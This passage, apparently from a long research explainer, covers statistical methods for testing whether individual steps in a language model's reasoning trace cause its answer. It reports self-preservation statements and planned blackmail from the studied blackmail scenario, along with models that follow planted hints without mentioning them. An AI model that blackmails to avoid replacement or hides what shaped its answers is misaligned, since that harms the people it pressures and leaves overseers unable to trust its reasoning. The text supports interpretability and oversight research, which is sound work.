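| Handwritten | 64.7% | 78.5% | 10.7% | 7.5% | 24.5% | 14.0% |
| Another model | 64.2% | 70.5% | 9.7% | 3.8% | 26.1% | 25.7% |
| Same model, other context | 62.0% | 77.8% | 10.3% | 4.5% | 27.6% | 17.8% |

The models ignored resampled sentences less often than off-policy ones. In the blackmail scenario, however, they changed their plans almost as often after an off-policy sentence (62 to 65% of the time) as after a resampled one (67%), so the local changes explain little of the difference in final outcomes. A new plan isn't always better. For example, after the handwritten "But wait, is this really the right approach?", one model stopped thinking about Kyle's passcode and considered reporting his affair to get him removed. The table also leaves out passages without an insertion, which would show how often plans change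 anyway. Chance plays a part, because the resampled sentence "However, that's speculative", inserted at the same point in the same trace, had no effect in one continuation and changed the plan in another.

The local pattern was different for mathematics problems, where the models ignored 32% of resampled sentences but only 9% of handwritten ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context.

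A larger effect doesn't prove that on-policy replacement is the more accurate method. Resampled sentences are usually specific to the problem, while many of the handwritten ones are generic, so the two may differ in content as well as origin. The stronger argument for on-policy replacement is that it compares the recorded step with other steps the model could have taken.

### How models respond to foreign text

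In a slide presentation, Macar and colleagues propose that a model ignores or overwrites an off-policy sentence because it reads as "not me" or "not relevant". Other evidence favours the second explanation. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) altered the traces of four open models and warned the models of possible changes. The models were usually only slightly better than chance at telling altered traces from intact ones, and no better with their own traces than with another model's. But when told that a trace contained one inserted step, they located an irrelevant step between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time on one set of questions. They almost never located a deleted or paraphrased step. This fits the blackmail results, where sentences from the same model in a different context worked no better than sentences from another model.

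A model can respond to an edit without mentioning it. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B add three-digit numbers in a fixed series of steps. When they changed a digit in one step, the next result changed to match in only 21.1% of cases, which suggests that the model hardly relied on that step.

The researchers then repeated the test with the network's attention to earlier tokens fixed to the patterns from unedited runs. The result matched the altered digit in 73.3% of cases, compared with 14.7% when they used patterns from other edited runs. The edit had therefore weakened the connection the test was meant to measure, and the unedited step may have mattered far more than the first test suggested. Kang and colleagues let the model continue freely and read 60 of the continuations. The model openly corrected the error in 73% of them.

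Another experiment suggests that text edits can also exaggerate a step's role. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave two small Qwen3 models invented facts about made-up names and asked them to follow a chain of two to six links. The models had to state each intermediate name. For every link, the researchers altered one fact so that the step would give a different name and lead to a known different answer. They then tested the step in two ways:

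- **Text editing.** They replaced the name in the written step and had the model continue.
- **Activation patching.** They left the written name unchanged but replaced the network's internal values at that point, called activations, with those from a run in which the model had written the other name.

A step counted as load-bearing if the answer changed to the one the researchers had predicted. For Qwen3-4B, this happened in 88.2% of text edits and 76.9% of activation patches at the main layer they studied. Patching a random position produced the predicted answer in 11.3% of cases. Among steps that underwent both tests, 111 passed only the text test and 14 passed only the activation test. The gap between the two tests' success rates was widest on the easiest problems, at 20 percentage points for two links and 7 for six. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, 68% of steps in two-link problems were load-bearing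 under the activation test, compared with 30% in six-link problems.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how often a step carries the computation behind an answer, and that researchers should treat its results as upper limits. But even when they used activation patching on the underlying fact in the prompt, the answer changed as predicted only 83% of the time, compared with 88.2% for text edits. Some of the gap between the two methods may therefore come from patches that didn't fully transfer the new name. Changing the text is also the more direct way to test whether the written sentence affected the answer.

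The two experiments differ in how easily the model could repair the edit. GPT-OSS-20B can add 352 and 70 again on its own, so it often corrected a wrong digit. The Qwen models needed the stated name to look up the next fact, and they mostly used whatever name the trace gave. The effect of a planted error can therefore reflect how easily a model can redo a step more than what the original step contributed.

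### When the removed thought comes back

An on-policy replacement changes one sentence, but the model may express the original thought later in the trace. The agent might first write "Let me check the invoice number" and then, five sentences later, "The manager has presumably approved this." Macar and colleagues measure this persistence with a resilience score:

1. Resample the trace from the position of the target sentence.
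2. Among the new sentences, find the one closest in meaning to the target, using sentence embeddings.
3. If the similarity is above a threshold, count one round, move to that sentence and resample from there.
4. Stop when no new sentence is similar enough, or after a maximum number of rounds.

The score is the number of rounds that the thought survives. The procedure searches all the new sentences for a match, so a longer continuation gives it more chances to find one. Sentences near the start of a trace have longer continuations and may score higher for that reason alone.

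Their second measure, counterfactual++ importance, compares the distribution of outcomes with the sentence present to the distribution when its content is absent from the whole trace. It keeps a rollout only if the replacement has a different meaning and no later sentence resembles the original. The formula is otherwise the same KL divergence as for counterfactual importance:

D(A(before, content absent throughout) ‖ A(after)).

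Self-preservation statements, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations," had the lowest resilience in all four models and disappeared after about one to four rounds. Their counterfactual++ importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. With only two outcomes and a blackmail rate near 50%, this would be a difference of about 2 to 4 percentage points. Inserting such statements also had almost no effect, whether they were on-policy or off-policy.

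Sentences in which the models planned the blackmail were harder to remove and had higher counterfactual++ importance, whereas ordinary counterfactual importance was similar for every type of sentence. Under the labelling instructions, plans that stressed survival counted as self-preservation, which should have raised that group's score if anything. Macar and colleagues infer that the models' talk of survival was mostly a rationalisation, and that the blackmail came from spotting the leverage and making a plan. These results are for types of sentence, so they don't establish what a survival statement did in any one trace.

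### Selecting rollouts by what happens later

Counterfactual++ importance applies two filters. Only the first, which discards rollouts whose replacement sentence is too similar in meaning to the original, is safe, because it uses nothing that comes after the replacement. A reviewer could instead resample the sentence until its meaning differs, and only then let the model continue. Both methods give the same distribution of answers, and both estimate the q in the weighted average above.

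The second filter selects rollouts by their later text, which can depend on the same things as the answer. Suppose the sentence about the manager has no effect, and the agent approves the payment in 50% of rollouts with or without it. In half the rollouts after the replacement, the agent compares the invoice with last month's, finds nothing odd and approves the payment. In the other half, it compares the invoice with the purchase order, finds a discrepancy and holds the payment. The agent is more likely to remark that the manager has probably signed off when it has found nothing odd, but the remark doesn't affect its decision.

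| What the agent does after the replacement | Rollouts | The thought returns | The thought stays away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds nothing odd and approves | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Finds a discrepancy and holds | 50 | 10 | 40 |

The second filter keeps the 50 rollouts in the last column, and only 10 of them end in approval. The reviewer would estimate q as 0.2 instead of 0.5 and conclude that the sentence was necessary for at least 60% of approvals. The filter can also make the estimate too high. If the thought returned in 10 of the approvals and 40 of the refusals, the reviewer would estimate q as 0.8, and a sentence that raised approvals from 50% to 80% would appear to have no effect.

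Medical researchers face this problem when patients in a trial stop following their assigned treatment, because dropping those patients from the analysis usually biases the result. *Interval-cohort designs and bias in the estimation of per-protocol effects* gives the example of a heart drug whose users may look healthier only because people who keep taking it also tend to take blood pressure medicine. *Defining and Estimating Intervention Effects for Groups* gives an example in which a treatment has no effect on anyone's risk of a heart attack. Among patients who later develop kidney failure, the risk still differs by six percentage points between the treated and untreated groups, because the treatment affects who develops kidney failure. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), comparing treated and untreated people who had the same later event generally has no causal meaning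 unless the treatment leaves that event unchanged.

The bias could be serious for sentences that plan blackmail. A trace that ends in blackmail will usually contain a plan for it somewhere, so rollouts without one will mostly end differently. A high counterfactual++ score may partly reflect this overlap between the plan and the outcome. The low scores for self-preservation are less suspect, because those statements were easier to remove and the filter probably discarded fewer rollouts. The distortion in an outcome's rate can't exceed the share of rollouts that the second filter discards, so publishing that share would let readers work out how far off each result might be.

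### Blocking the thought as it appears

A reviewer can avoid this bias by intervening during the rollout:

1. Sample a replacement with a different meaning at the chosen point.
2. Let the model write the next sentence.
3. If that sentence expresses the removed thought, discard only that sentence and sample another from the same prefix.
4. Continue to the end and count every rollout.

In the example, the agent still finds nothing odd in half the rollouts and approves, so this method gives the correct q of 0.5. The resilience procedure also goes back to the point where a thought returns, but with this method the reviewer never drops a rollout because of its later text.

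Discarding complete outputs that break a rule can produce a different distribution from blocking forbidden tokens during generation. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) gives an example in which a model writes three random binary digits and the output must contain exactly one 1. Discarding complete sequences that break the rule leaves 001, 010 and 100 equally likely. Blocking forbidden digits as the model writes gives 100 a probability of one half and each of the others a quarter.

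That work treats the step-by-step result as biased, as does *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025), because the aim there is to match the model's distribution over complete texts that obey the rule. A causal comparison needs the step-by-step result, because it preserves the model's earlier choices. The model would write 1 as its first digit half the time, and blocking doesn't change that rate. Filtering complete sequences lowers it to a third, because fewer acceptable sequences begin with 1. Filtering traces in the same way changes how often the agent finds a discrepancy in the invoice.

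Reviewers who already have complete rollouts can correct them with weights. Each rollout without the thought gets a weight of 1/p, where p is the product, over all its steps, of the probability that the step omits the thought given the text before it. In the example, the thought is absent from 20% of runs that find nothing odd and 80% of runs that find a discrepancy. The 10 remaining approvals therefore count as 10/0.2 = 50 and the 40 refusals as 40/0.8 = 50, which restores the rate of 0.5. Estimating these probabilities takes many extra samples, so blocking is simpler for new experiments.

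Neither method works if the model reaches a point where it almost always writes the thought. *A potential outcomes approach to defining and estimating gestational age-specific exposure effects* describes the equivalent requirement in medicine, that every participant must have been able to follow the treatment plan at each stage. When repeated draws produce no acceptable sentence, a handwritten one would let the rollout continue but bring back the problems of off-policy text. Dropping the rollout would bring back the selection bias. The reviewer can instead count all the stuck rollouts first as approvals and then as refusals, and report the range. If 10 of 100 rollouts get stuck and 27 of the other 90 end in approval, q is between 0.27 and 0.37.

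## How many samples does a claim about one step need?

In the payment example, we have so far treated 90 approvals in 100 rollouts as a rate of exactly 0.9, but another 100 rollouts from the same prefix might give 86 or 94. The number of rollouts a reviewer needs depends mostly on how small an effect they want to detect and whether they picked the step before or after looking at the counts.

### The error in p − q

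Each rollout either gives the answer or doesn't, so its outcome has a variance of p(1 − p) with the step and q(1 − q) without it. Averaging n independent rollouts divides the variance by n, and the variances of the two sides add up. The standard error of the estimated effect is therefore

SE = √([p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / n).

For the payment, the standard error is √(0.30/100), or 0.055. The 95% interval for the average effect of the sentence about the manager, which extends 1.96 standard errors each way, is therefore 0.49 to 0.71. The standard error is largest when both rates are 0.5. Bürger and colleagues put this worst case at 0.071 for 100 rollouts per side and 0.022 for 1,000.

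The same formula can be used for planning. A test at the usual 5% level reports an effect if the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. A true effect of exactly that size would pass only half the time, because the estimate is as likely to fall below the true value as above it. To pass 80% of the time, the effect has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. Statisticians call this 80% the power of the test. Setting p − q equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

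n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)².

| Rate with the step, p | Rate without it, q | Rollouts needed per side |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 7 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 385 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 432 |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 765 |
| 0.51 | 0.50 | 39,200 |

The formula is unreliable for very small samples, so a reviewer should run at least about 20 rollouts even when it gives seven. Halving the effect size roughly quadruples the number of rollouts needed.

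Du and colleagues ran 50 rollouts at each prefix. They calculate that a single comparison of two prefixes can reliably detect an effect of 0.28 in the worst case, or 0.17 if the answer's rate is near 10%. Detecting an effect of 0.1 in the worst case would take about 392 rollouts at each prefix. They also mention an earlier method for scoring steps that used only eight rollouts. By the same calculation, the smallest effect it could reliably detect is 0.70.

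### From the two rates to the probability of necessity

Tian and Pearl derived their bounds for samples large enough to estimate the rates accurately. *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation* (Cheng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) works out how precise the bounds are when samples are limited. It uses the delta method, which multiplies the error in each rate by how steeply the bound changes with that rate.

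The lower limit on the probability of necessity (PN) is 1 − q/p. The delta method works best here on the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is

√[(1 − p)/(np) + (1 − q)/(nq)].

For 90 and 30 approvals in 100, this is √(0.1/90 + 0.7/30) = 0.156. The estimated ratio is 0.333. Dividing and multiplying it by e^(1.96 × 0.156) = 1.36 gives an interval from 0.245 to 0.453. Subtracting these values from 1 gives an interval from 0.55 to 0.75 for the lower limit on PN. The same method gives 0.67 to 0.90 for the upper limit, (1 − q)/p. The table shows both intervals for larger samples with the same observed rates.

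| Rollouts per side | Lower limit on PN | Upper limit on PN | Range allowing for both errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.55 to 0.75 | 0.67 to 0.90 | 0.55 to 0.90 |
| 400 | 0.61 to 0.71 | 0.72 to 0.84 | 0.61 to 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 to 0.70 | 0.74 to 0.81 | 0.63 to 0.81 |
| 10,000 | 0.66 to 0.68 | 0.77 to 0.79 | 0.66 to 0.79 |
| Unlimited | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.67 to 0.78 |

With 100 rollouts per side, the reviewer can say with 95% confidence that PN is between 0.55 and 0.90. About two-thirds of that width comes from sampling error, which more rollouts will reduce. The other 0.11 is the gap between the bounds themselves and would remain however many rollouts the reviewer ran. Going from 1,000 rollouts to 10,000 narrows the range by only about 0.05, so at that point the reviewer would learn more from a good argument about whether the sentence ever prevents an approval.

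Cheng and colleagues also identify a case in which the usual intervals fail. The full formula for the lower limit is the larger of 0 and 1 − q/p, which has a kink where p equals q. At that point, the errors in the estimated limit no longer follow a bell curve. The ordinary bootstrap, which estimates error by redrawing from the data, also fails there, so they use a numerical method designed for kinks.

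This situation is common for a reviewer, because p equals q whenever a step has no average effect. If both rates are 0.5, the true lower limit is 0. The estimate can't be negative, so chance can only push it up. With 100 rollouts on each side, it will be positive about half the time and 0.05 on average. A simple way to avoid this problem is to calculate the interval for q/p, convert it to an interval for 1 − q/p, and only then replace any negative values with 0.

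### When the answer never appears

If no rollout without the step gives the answer, the estimate of q and the formula's standard error are both 0, which wrongly suggests certainty. In *REIN*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) derive a better limit for a related purpose. They train models to answer "I don't know" when none of a group of sampled answers is correct, and they wanted to know how strongly such a failure suggests that the model can't answer the question.

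If the true rate is u, the chance of seeing no event in K rollouts is (1 − u)ᴷ. The largest u for which this chance is still 5% is

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/K).

When an outcome appears in none of K rollouts, Huang and colleagues give the 95% upper limit on its probability as 31.2% for 8 rollouts, 17.1% for 16, 8.9% for 32 and 4.6% for 64. For larger samples, 3/K is a good approximation.

These limits matter most for rare actions. Suppose an agent deletes a log file in 2 of 100 rollouts with a suspicious sentence and in none of 100 without it. The estimated lower limit on PN is 1, which would mean that every deletion depended on the sentence. But q could be as high as 3%, above the 2% observed with the sentence, so the data are compatible with no effect. If the agent had deleted the file in 50 of 100 rollouts with the sentence, finding no deletions without it would be strong evidence of an effect.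 Even with q at 3%, the lower limit on PN would be about 0.94, before allowing for the error in p.

An earlier example assumed a q of only 0.05%. Showing that q is that low would take about 6,000 rollouts with no events. But if q really were 0.05%, that many rollouts would contain about three events on average, so the reviewer would probably need many more. Showing that a step was necessary for a rare action may therefore take too many rollouts to be practical.

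### Discarded rollouts and inflated scores

Filtering out replacement sentences that mean the same as the original shrinks only the sample of rollouts without the step. If m of those n rollouts remain, the variance of the estimated effect is p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/m. In the payment example, losing half of the 100 rollouts without the step raises the standard error from 0.055 to 0.071. Keeping only 5 raises it to 0.21.

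The reviewer can avoid most of this extra sampling by applying the filter before generating the rest of the rollout. Sentences in the traces that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged about 29 tokens, while a continuation from the middle of a trace would take about 2,100. If 19 of every 20 proposed sentences repeat the original thought, resampling them before continuing adds about a quarter to the amount of text generated, whereas discarding completed rollouts would multiply it by 20.

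Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the basis of several importance scores, has a further problem. It can't be negative, so chance differences between two samples always raise it. If a step has no effect, there are k possible answers and none is very rare, the average estimate is approximately

(k − 1)/2 × (1/n + 1/m).

With two possible answers and 100 rollouts on each side, a step that has no effect gets an estimated divergence of 0.01 on average. A real shift of seven percentage points from a rate near 50% would produce the same divergence. With five possible answers, the average rises to 0.04. If only five replacements pass the filter, the average for two answers is about 0.1, equivalent to a shift of 21 points. Few replacements pass when the model nearly always writes the same step, so the bias is largest for those steps, and comparing raw scores can make predictable steps look influential.

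Macar and colleagues reported scores of 0.001 to 0.003 for self-preservation statements. These are lower than chance would usually produce with 100 rollouts per side, so they are consistent with no effect, as the researchers concluded. For any other score, a reviewer can measure the bias by pooling the rollouts from both sides, splitting them at random into groups of the original sizes and recalculating the divergence. The average over many random splits is the score to expect from chance.

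### Testing every step of a trace

A monitor usually flags one sentence for its content, and a reviewer who tests only that sentence can use the sample sizes above. Searching a whole trace for the influential step is harder. In a trace of 144 sentences, the average length in *Thought Anchors*, testing every sentence at the 5% level would flag about seven even if none had any effect.

Some of these false alarms come in pairs because neighbouring sentences share a set of rollouts. If 50 rollouts from one prefix happen to include too many approvals, the last sentence of that prefix seems to make approval more likely, and the sentence after it seems to make approval less likely.

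The simplest correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. For 144 sentences, the estimate then has to be 3.58 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96, and detecting an effect of 0.1 takes about 980 rollouts per prefix instead of 392, or roughly 140,000 for one trace. A milder correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged steps, but it too makes real effects harder to detect, especially in long traces.

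### Pooling neighbouring steps

Du and colleagues avoid much of this loss by combining the rollouts from neighbouring prefixes. If several steps in a row have no effect, the probability of the answer is the same at every prefix among them, so all their rollouts estimate the same number. A stretch of 25 steps provides 1,250 rollouts without any extra sampling. They use these combined rollouts to decide which steps to call consequential.

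The method first divides the trace into segments and fits one constant rate to each. If K of the N rollouts in a segment reach the original answer, and p̂ is K/N, the cost of the segment is

−[K ln p̂ + (N − K) ln(1 − p̂)].

A segment's score is lower when a single rate fits its counts well. Adding segments always improves the fit, so each boundary adds a fixed penalty, and an algorithm called PELT finds the division with the lowest total score. Du and colleagues simulated traces in which the rate never changes and chose the penalty so that at most 2% of them received a boundary. The penalties ranged from 5 to 8 and were higher for longer traces.

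Suppose the true rate jumps from 50% to 60%. With 25 prefixes on each side of the jump, placing a boundary there lowers the loss by about 13 on average, well above a typical penalty of 6. With ten prefixes on each side, it lowers the loss by only about 5. In simulations by Du and colleagues, the method, with a penalty of 6, detected jumps of this size 96% of the time with 25 prefixes on each side and 54% of the time with ten.

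The next stage applies their standard for a consequential step to the pooled counts on both sides of each boundary. The standard requires at least 95% confidence in a change of more than ten percentage points, and 10,061 of the 17,310 boundaries met it.

In the last stage, the researchers check whether the jump belongs to one particular step. They slide the boundary across the two neighbouring segments and discard it if another position fits almost as well as the best one, because they then can't tell from the data which step was responsible. This left 7,563 steps, with a median jump of about 31 points. From simulations, they expect about 97 to 98% of these labels to be on exactly the right step.

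They compared the method with separate tests of each step, using simulated traces with one jump or none. The separate tests also checked whether the change exceeded ten percentage points. The ranges cover four model configurations.

| | Pooled method | Separate tests | Separate tests with Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a jump of 0.15 | 46–54% | 18–19% | at most 1.3% |
| Finds a jump of 0.20 | 73–77% | 38–42% | at most 4.8% |
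| Finds a jump of 0.30 | 96% | 81–82% | at most 33% |
| Labels a step in a trace with no jump | 0.01–0.04% | 14–25% | at most 0.2% |

When the separate tests were loosened enough to find as many jumps as the pooled method, they also labeled a step as a jump in about half of the traces that had none.

The true effect of each step in a real trace is unknown, so the researchers split the 50 rollouts at each prefix into two halves, selected steps using one half and checked them with the other. The second half confirmed 97 to 99% of the pooled method's selections, compared with 10 to 36% for separate tests. The comparison somewhat favors the pooled method, because that method selects mostly large jumps, which are easier for any method to confirm. It still shows that most steps flagged by separate tests with a few dozen rollouts are false alarms.

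### What the pooled method misses

A step without the label may still affect the answer, because the method misses about half of all jumps of 0.15 and discards any it can't attribute to a single step. The small share of steps it labels therefore probably undercounts the steps that shift the answer by more than ten points.

It also measures only advantage. Estimating q requires separate rollouts for each step, because each step needs its own replacements.

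The method fails mainly when the probability of the answer climbs gradually, because it models every trace as flat stretches separated by sudden jumps and has to place the rise at particular steps. Du and colleagues simulated steady climbs in which no single step was responsible. The method wrongly labeled a single step as consequential in 81% of traces when the climb was spread over five steps, and in 67% when it was spread over ten.

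To see how often this might happen, the researchers divided real traces again with half the usual penalty and looked for runs of small jumps in the same direction. When the outcome was the original answer, they found such runs in 4 to 13% of traces, depending on the model, and most often for the model in thinking mode. Even at these rates, gradual climbs matter to a reviewer who intends to blame one sentence for an approval. Before relying on a label, the reviewer should look at the rates on both sides of the step and run several hundred new rollouts immediately before and after it.

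### The winner's curse

The new rollouts are also needed because some of the apparent effect of a step that stands out in a search is probably due to luck, a problem known as the winner's curse. Suppose a trace has 144 steps with no effect, the agent approves half the time throughout, and the reviewer runs 100 rollouts on each side of every step. If the errors are independent, the step with the largest estimate will seem to raise the approval rate by about 19 percentage points. Its estimated lower limit on PN will be about 0.3, although the true value is 0.

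Bürger and colleagues dealt with this problem when they studied whether models mention the prompt details that influence their answers. They estimated how much including each detail, such as a patient's sex, raised the rate of a target answer, and kept only details with an estimated effect above 0.08. For each remaining detail, they compared how often the model mentioned its influence with the excess fraction, which is the smallest share of answers that must be due to the detail.

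The sample size determines how many details pass by chance. If a detail has no effect and both rates are 50%, its estimated effect will still reach 0.08 about 14% of the time with 100 rollouts per side, but only 0.018% of the time with 1,000. The study used 1,000 rollouts per side.

Even then, a detail with a true effect close to 0.08 passes only if its estimate is high enough, so the estimates that pass tend to be too high. An inflated effect also inflates the excess fraction, which makes the model seem to mention the influence less often than it should. Reusing the same rollouts would therefore have made the models look less open about their reasoning than they were.

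Bürger and colleagues used sample splitting to prevent this. They used one batch of 1,000 rollouts per side to choose which details to keep, and a second, independent batch for all the estimates for those details. Luck in the first batch doesn't affect the second, so the selection bias disappears. Two small biases remain, because their score is a ratio and they cap it at 1. Splitting takes twice as many rollouts as using a single batch, and the estimates are no more precise.

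They sampled in stages, which usually cut the compute for the experiments by a factor of two to five. They began with 200 rollouts in the condition without the detail and dropped any detail whose estimated effect was below 0.03. The chance of dropping a detail with a real effect is at most 9% if the true effect is 0.08, at most 3% if it is 0.10, and less than 0.1% if it is 0.15.

A reviewer can search a trace in the same way. Running 50 rollouts at each of 144 steps takes 7,200 rollouts. If this turns up five candidates, running 400 new rollouts on each side of every candidate adds 4,000. Running 392 rollouts at every step from the start would take more than 56,000. The final estimates for the five candidates should come only from the new rollouts.

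### One trace or many?

In their blackmail experiments, Macar and colleagues ran 100 rollouts for every sentence of a few traces. In their résumé study, they ran only one rollout per sentence but used far more traces. They chose eight résumés on which Qwen3-8B's decisions were mixed, with an average interview rate of 46%, and gave each résumé four different names. They used 500 traces for each combination of résumé and name, or 16,000 in all. They then sorted the sentences from each résumé's traces into 32 clusters and averaged the change in the interview rate across each cluster.

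With one rollout before a sentence and one after it, the estimated effect of that sentence is −1, 0 or 1, and the standard error can be as high as 0.71. Averaging the estimates over a cluster of 5,000 sentences reduces the standard error to about 0.01.

For measuring a type of sentence, this is the most efficient way to spend a fixed number of rollouts. Suppose a researcher samples m sentences, runs k rollouts on each side of every one, and the true effects of the sentences have a standard deviation of s. When the rates are near 50%, the variance of the average effect is approximately

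s²/m + 1/(2mk).

If the total mk is fixed at 10,000 and s is 0.2, the standard error is 0.021 with 100 rollouts for each of 100 sentences and 0.007 with one rollout for each of 10,000 sentences. More sentences reduce both terms, while more rollouts of the same sentence reduce only the second. This comparison ignores the compute needed to generate the traces that supply the sentences.

The design still compares each sentence with its own prefix, unlike a simple count of how often sentences and decisions occur together. In the résumé study, 99% of traces containing a sentence like "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in a rejection, but the sentence had a tiny effect because the earlier text had already determined the decision.

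A cluster with an average effect of zero might contain only sentences that do nothing, or equal numbers of sentences that raise and lower the interview rate by 40 points. Two independent rollouts on each side would let researchers distinguish these cases, because the two estimates for a sentence would tend to agree if effects really differed between sentences. Finding out what one sentence did in one recorded trace still requires many rollouts from that trace.

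### Stopping early

Because rollouts cost money, a reviewer may want to check the counts along the way and stop once the result is clear. But the 95% guarantee of an ordinary confidence interval applies only to a single look at a sample size chosen in advance. If a step has no effect and the reviewer tests it at ten evenly spaced points during sampling, stopping at the first significant result, they will wrongly find an effect about 19% of the time instead of 5%.

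A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) recommends confidence sequences for experiments that alter the inside of a neural network, where researchers often watch the results as they arrive. The method works for any outcome with a fixed minimum and maximum, so it also suits rollouts.

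The simplest version divides the permitted 5% error among all possible sample sizes. The interval after n observations gets a share of 6 × 0.05/(π²n²), and these shares add up to exactly 5%. For outcomes between 0 and 1, the interval after n observations extends

√[ln(2/δₙ) / (2n)]

on either side of the average, where δₙ is that share. After 100 observations this is 0.26, compared with 0.14 for an interval of the same type that allows only one look.

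A reviewer of the payment could run rollouts in pairs, one with the sentence about the manager and one with a replacement, and track the difference between them. If the difference stays near 0.6, the interval will exclude zero after about 70 pairs. A difference of 0.1 would require about 4,200 pairs, roughly ten times the fixed sample size.

The simple version needs many of these extra samples because it assumes the outcomes are as variable as possible. A second version adjusts to the variation in the data by testing each possible value of the average with a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets that the next outcome will be above or below the proposed value, choosing each stake from the earlier results. If the proposed value is correct, the game is fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. The confidence sequence excludes every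 value against which the gambler reaches 20 dollars.

In experiments by Asiaee, betting needed 10 to 30 times fewer samples than the simple version. The savings are largest when the outcomes vary little, so a reviewer can expect smaller savings when an agent approves about half the time.

The reviewer can also stop when the effect is too small to matter, for example when the whole interval lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The winner's curse applies to early stopping too, because a reviewer who stops as soon as the interval excludes zero will tend to stop when the estimate is too high. The reviewer should therefore report the interval along with the estimate.

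## Can reasoning matter when no single step is decisive?

Many small steps can together change a model's answer even when none of them would change it alone. The reasoning may therefore have made a difference even if a search through the trace, using thousands of rollouts, finds no influential step.

### Fifty steps of 0.01

The advantages of consecutive steps add up to the total change in an answer's probability. Let V₀ be the probability of the trace's own answer given only the prompt, and let Vₜ be its probability after step t. For a trace of n steps, the total is

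(V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (Vₙ − Vₙ₋₁) = Vₙ − V₀ = 1 − V₀.

The last value is 1 because the finished trace contains the answer. If V₀ is 0.5, the advantages total 0.5. The whole rise may come from one step, or fifty steps may contribute 0.01 each. In the second case, no step comes near the ten-point standard for a consequential step, and detecting one step's effect would take about 39,000 rollouts per side.

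The whole trace is much easier to test than a single step. If the alternative is a new trace from the same prompt, p is 1 and q is V₀, so both bounds on the probability of necessity (PN) equal 1 − V₀. A hundred rollouts from the prompt would give an estimate of 0.5 ± 0.1. For each of the fifty steps, the lower bound on PN is only 1 to 2%. Subtracting each of these lower bounds from 1 and multiplying the results gives exactly 0.5, the chance that a new trace would reach the same answer.

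### Picking the answer after the fact

The same sum can also make reasoning seem to matter more than it did. Unless the prompt makes the answer certain, the total is positive, so at least one step must have raised the probability of the final answer. Suppose a model is equally likely to answer A or B and, after some empty remarks, writes "I'll go with B." The probability of B jumps from 0.5 to nearly 1. Had the model written "I'll go with A" instead, the probability of A would have risen by the same amount. Every trace for this question therefore contains an influential step, even if the reasoning contributed little.

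This happens because the reviewer measures advantage towards an answer known only at the end. If the reviewer chooses the answer in advance, a step's advantage averages zero over everything the model might write next, because the rate before the step is the average of the rates after all the possible steps. Suppose again that the payment agent approves in 40% of rollouts from the request alone. The advantages towards approval total 0.6 in the 40% of traces that approve and −0.4 in the rest, which averages to zero. The advantages towards each trace's own outcome total 0.6 in the traces that approve and 0.4 in the rest, which averages to 0.48. The average would also be 0.48 if the agent wrote nothing relevant and picked at random in its last sentence. In general, this average is 1 − Σₐ P(a)², where P(a) is the probability of answer a at the start, so it depends only on how uncertain the answer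 was at the start.

The step "I'll go with B" is a cause of the answer, since replacing it with "I'll go with A" would change the result, but it gives no reason for choosing B. A reviewer can check whether the choice was random by reading the other sentences that the model samples at the same point. If most of them pick one option or another without giving a reason, the choice was random.

Du and colleagues suspect something similar in wrong answers from Qwen3-1.7B with thinking mode off. The step that was most often consequential there was the statement of the final answer, so they think the model often invents an answer at the end instead of building towards it. They also repeated their analysis with a correct answer as the outcome instead of the trace's own answer, and the number of steps that met their standard fell from 7,563 to 3,600. One likely reason is that a trace can drift towards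 one of several wrong answers while the chance of a correct answer stays low.

An incident reviewer has to start from the outcome, because their task is to explain the incident. But to claim that a type of sentence generally promotes approval, the reviewer should measure its effect on approval in every trace, including those that end in refusal.

### Moving a trace to a prompt without the hint

Macar and colleagues studied 40 traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B that followed a professor's hint without mentioning it. They cut each trace after every sentence in turn, moved the part before the cut to a prompt without the hint, and sampled 100 rollouts from there, a method called transplant resampling. The rate of the hinted answer rose as more of the trace was included, and in most traces it rose gradually rather than jumping at one sentence. They call this "nudged reasoning" and think the hint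 biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to backtrack.

Part of this rise was inevitable because the researchers selected only traces that ended in the hinted answer, so every curve had to finish high. A trace that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would show a rise too. To show how much of the rise came from the hint, the researchers would need to compare the hinted traces with unhinted ones that reached the same answer, or use hinted traces selected without regard to their answers. They also counted the word "Wait", which appeared 30% less often in hinted traces than in unhinted ones. This is more direct evidence that the hint changed the reasoning, because it compares traces with and without the hint.

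*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) applied the method to 40 traces from the same model. The prompt contained a fabricated clinical claim supporting a wrong option for half of the traces, and only an assertion that the wrong option was correct for the other half. None of the traces mentioned the planted text. The researchers sampled 30 rollouts at every fourth sentence, for a total of 28,870. In a reverse test, they moved 40 traces that had resisted the planted text to a prompt that contained it.

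| Median result | Fabricated claim | Bare assertion |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer reaches 50%, as a share of the trace | 35% | 72% |
| In traces that resisted, wrong answer falls to 50% | 29% | 55% |

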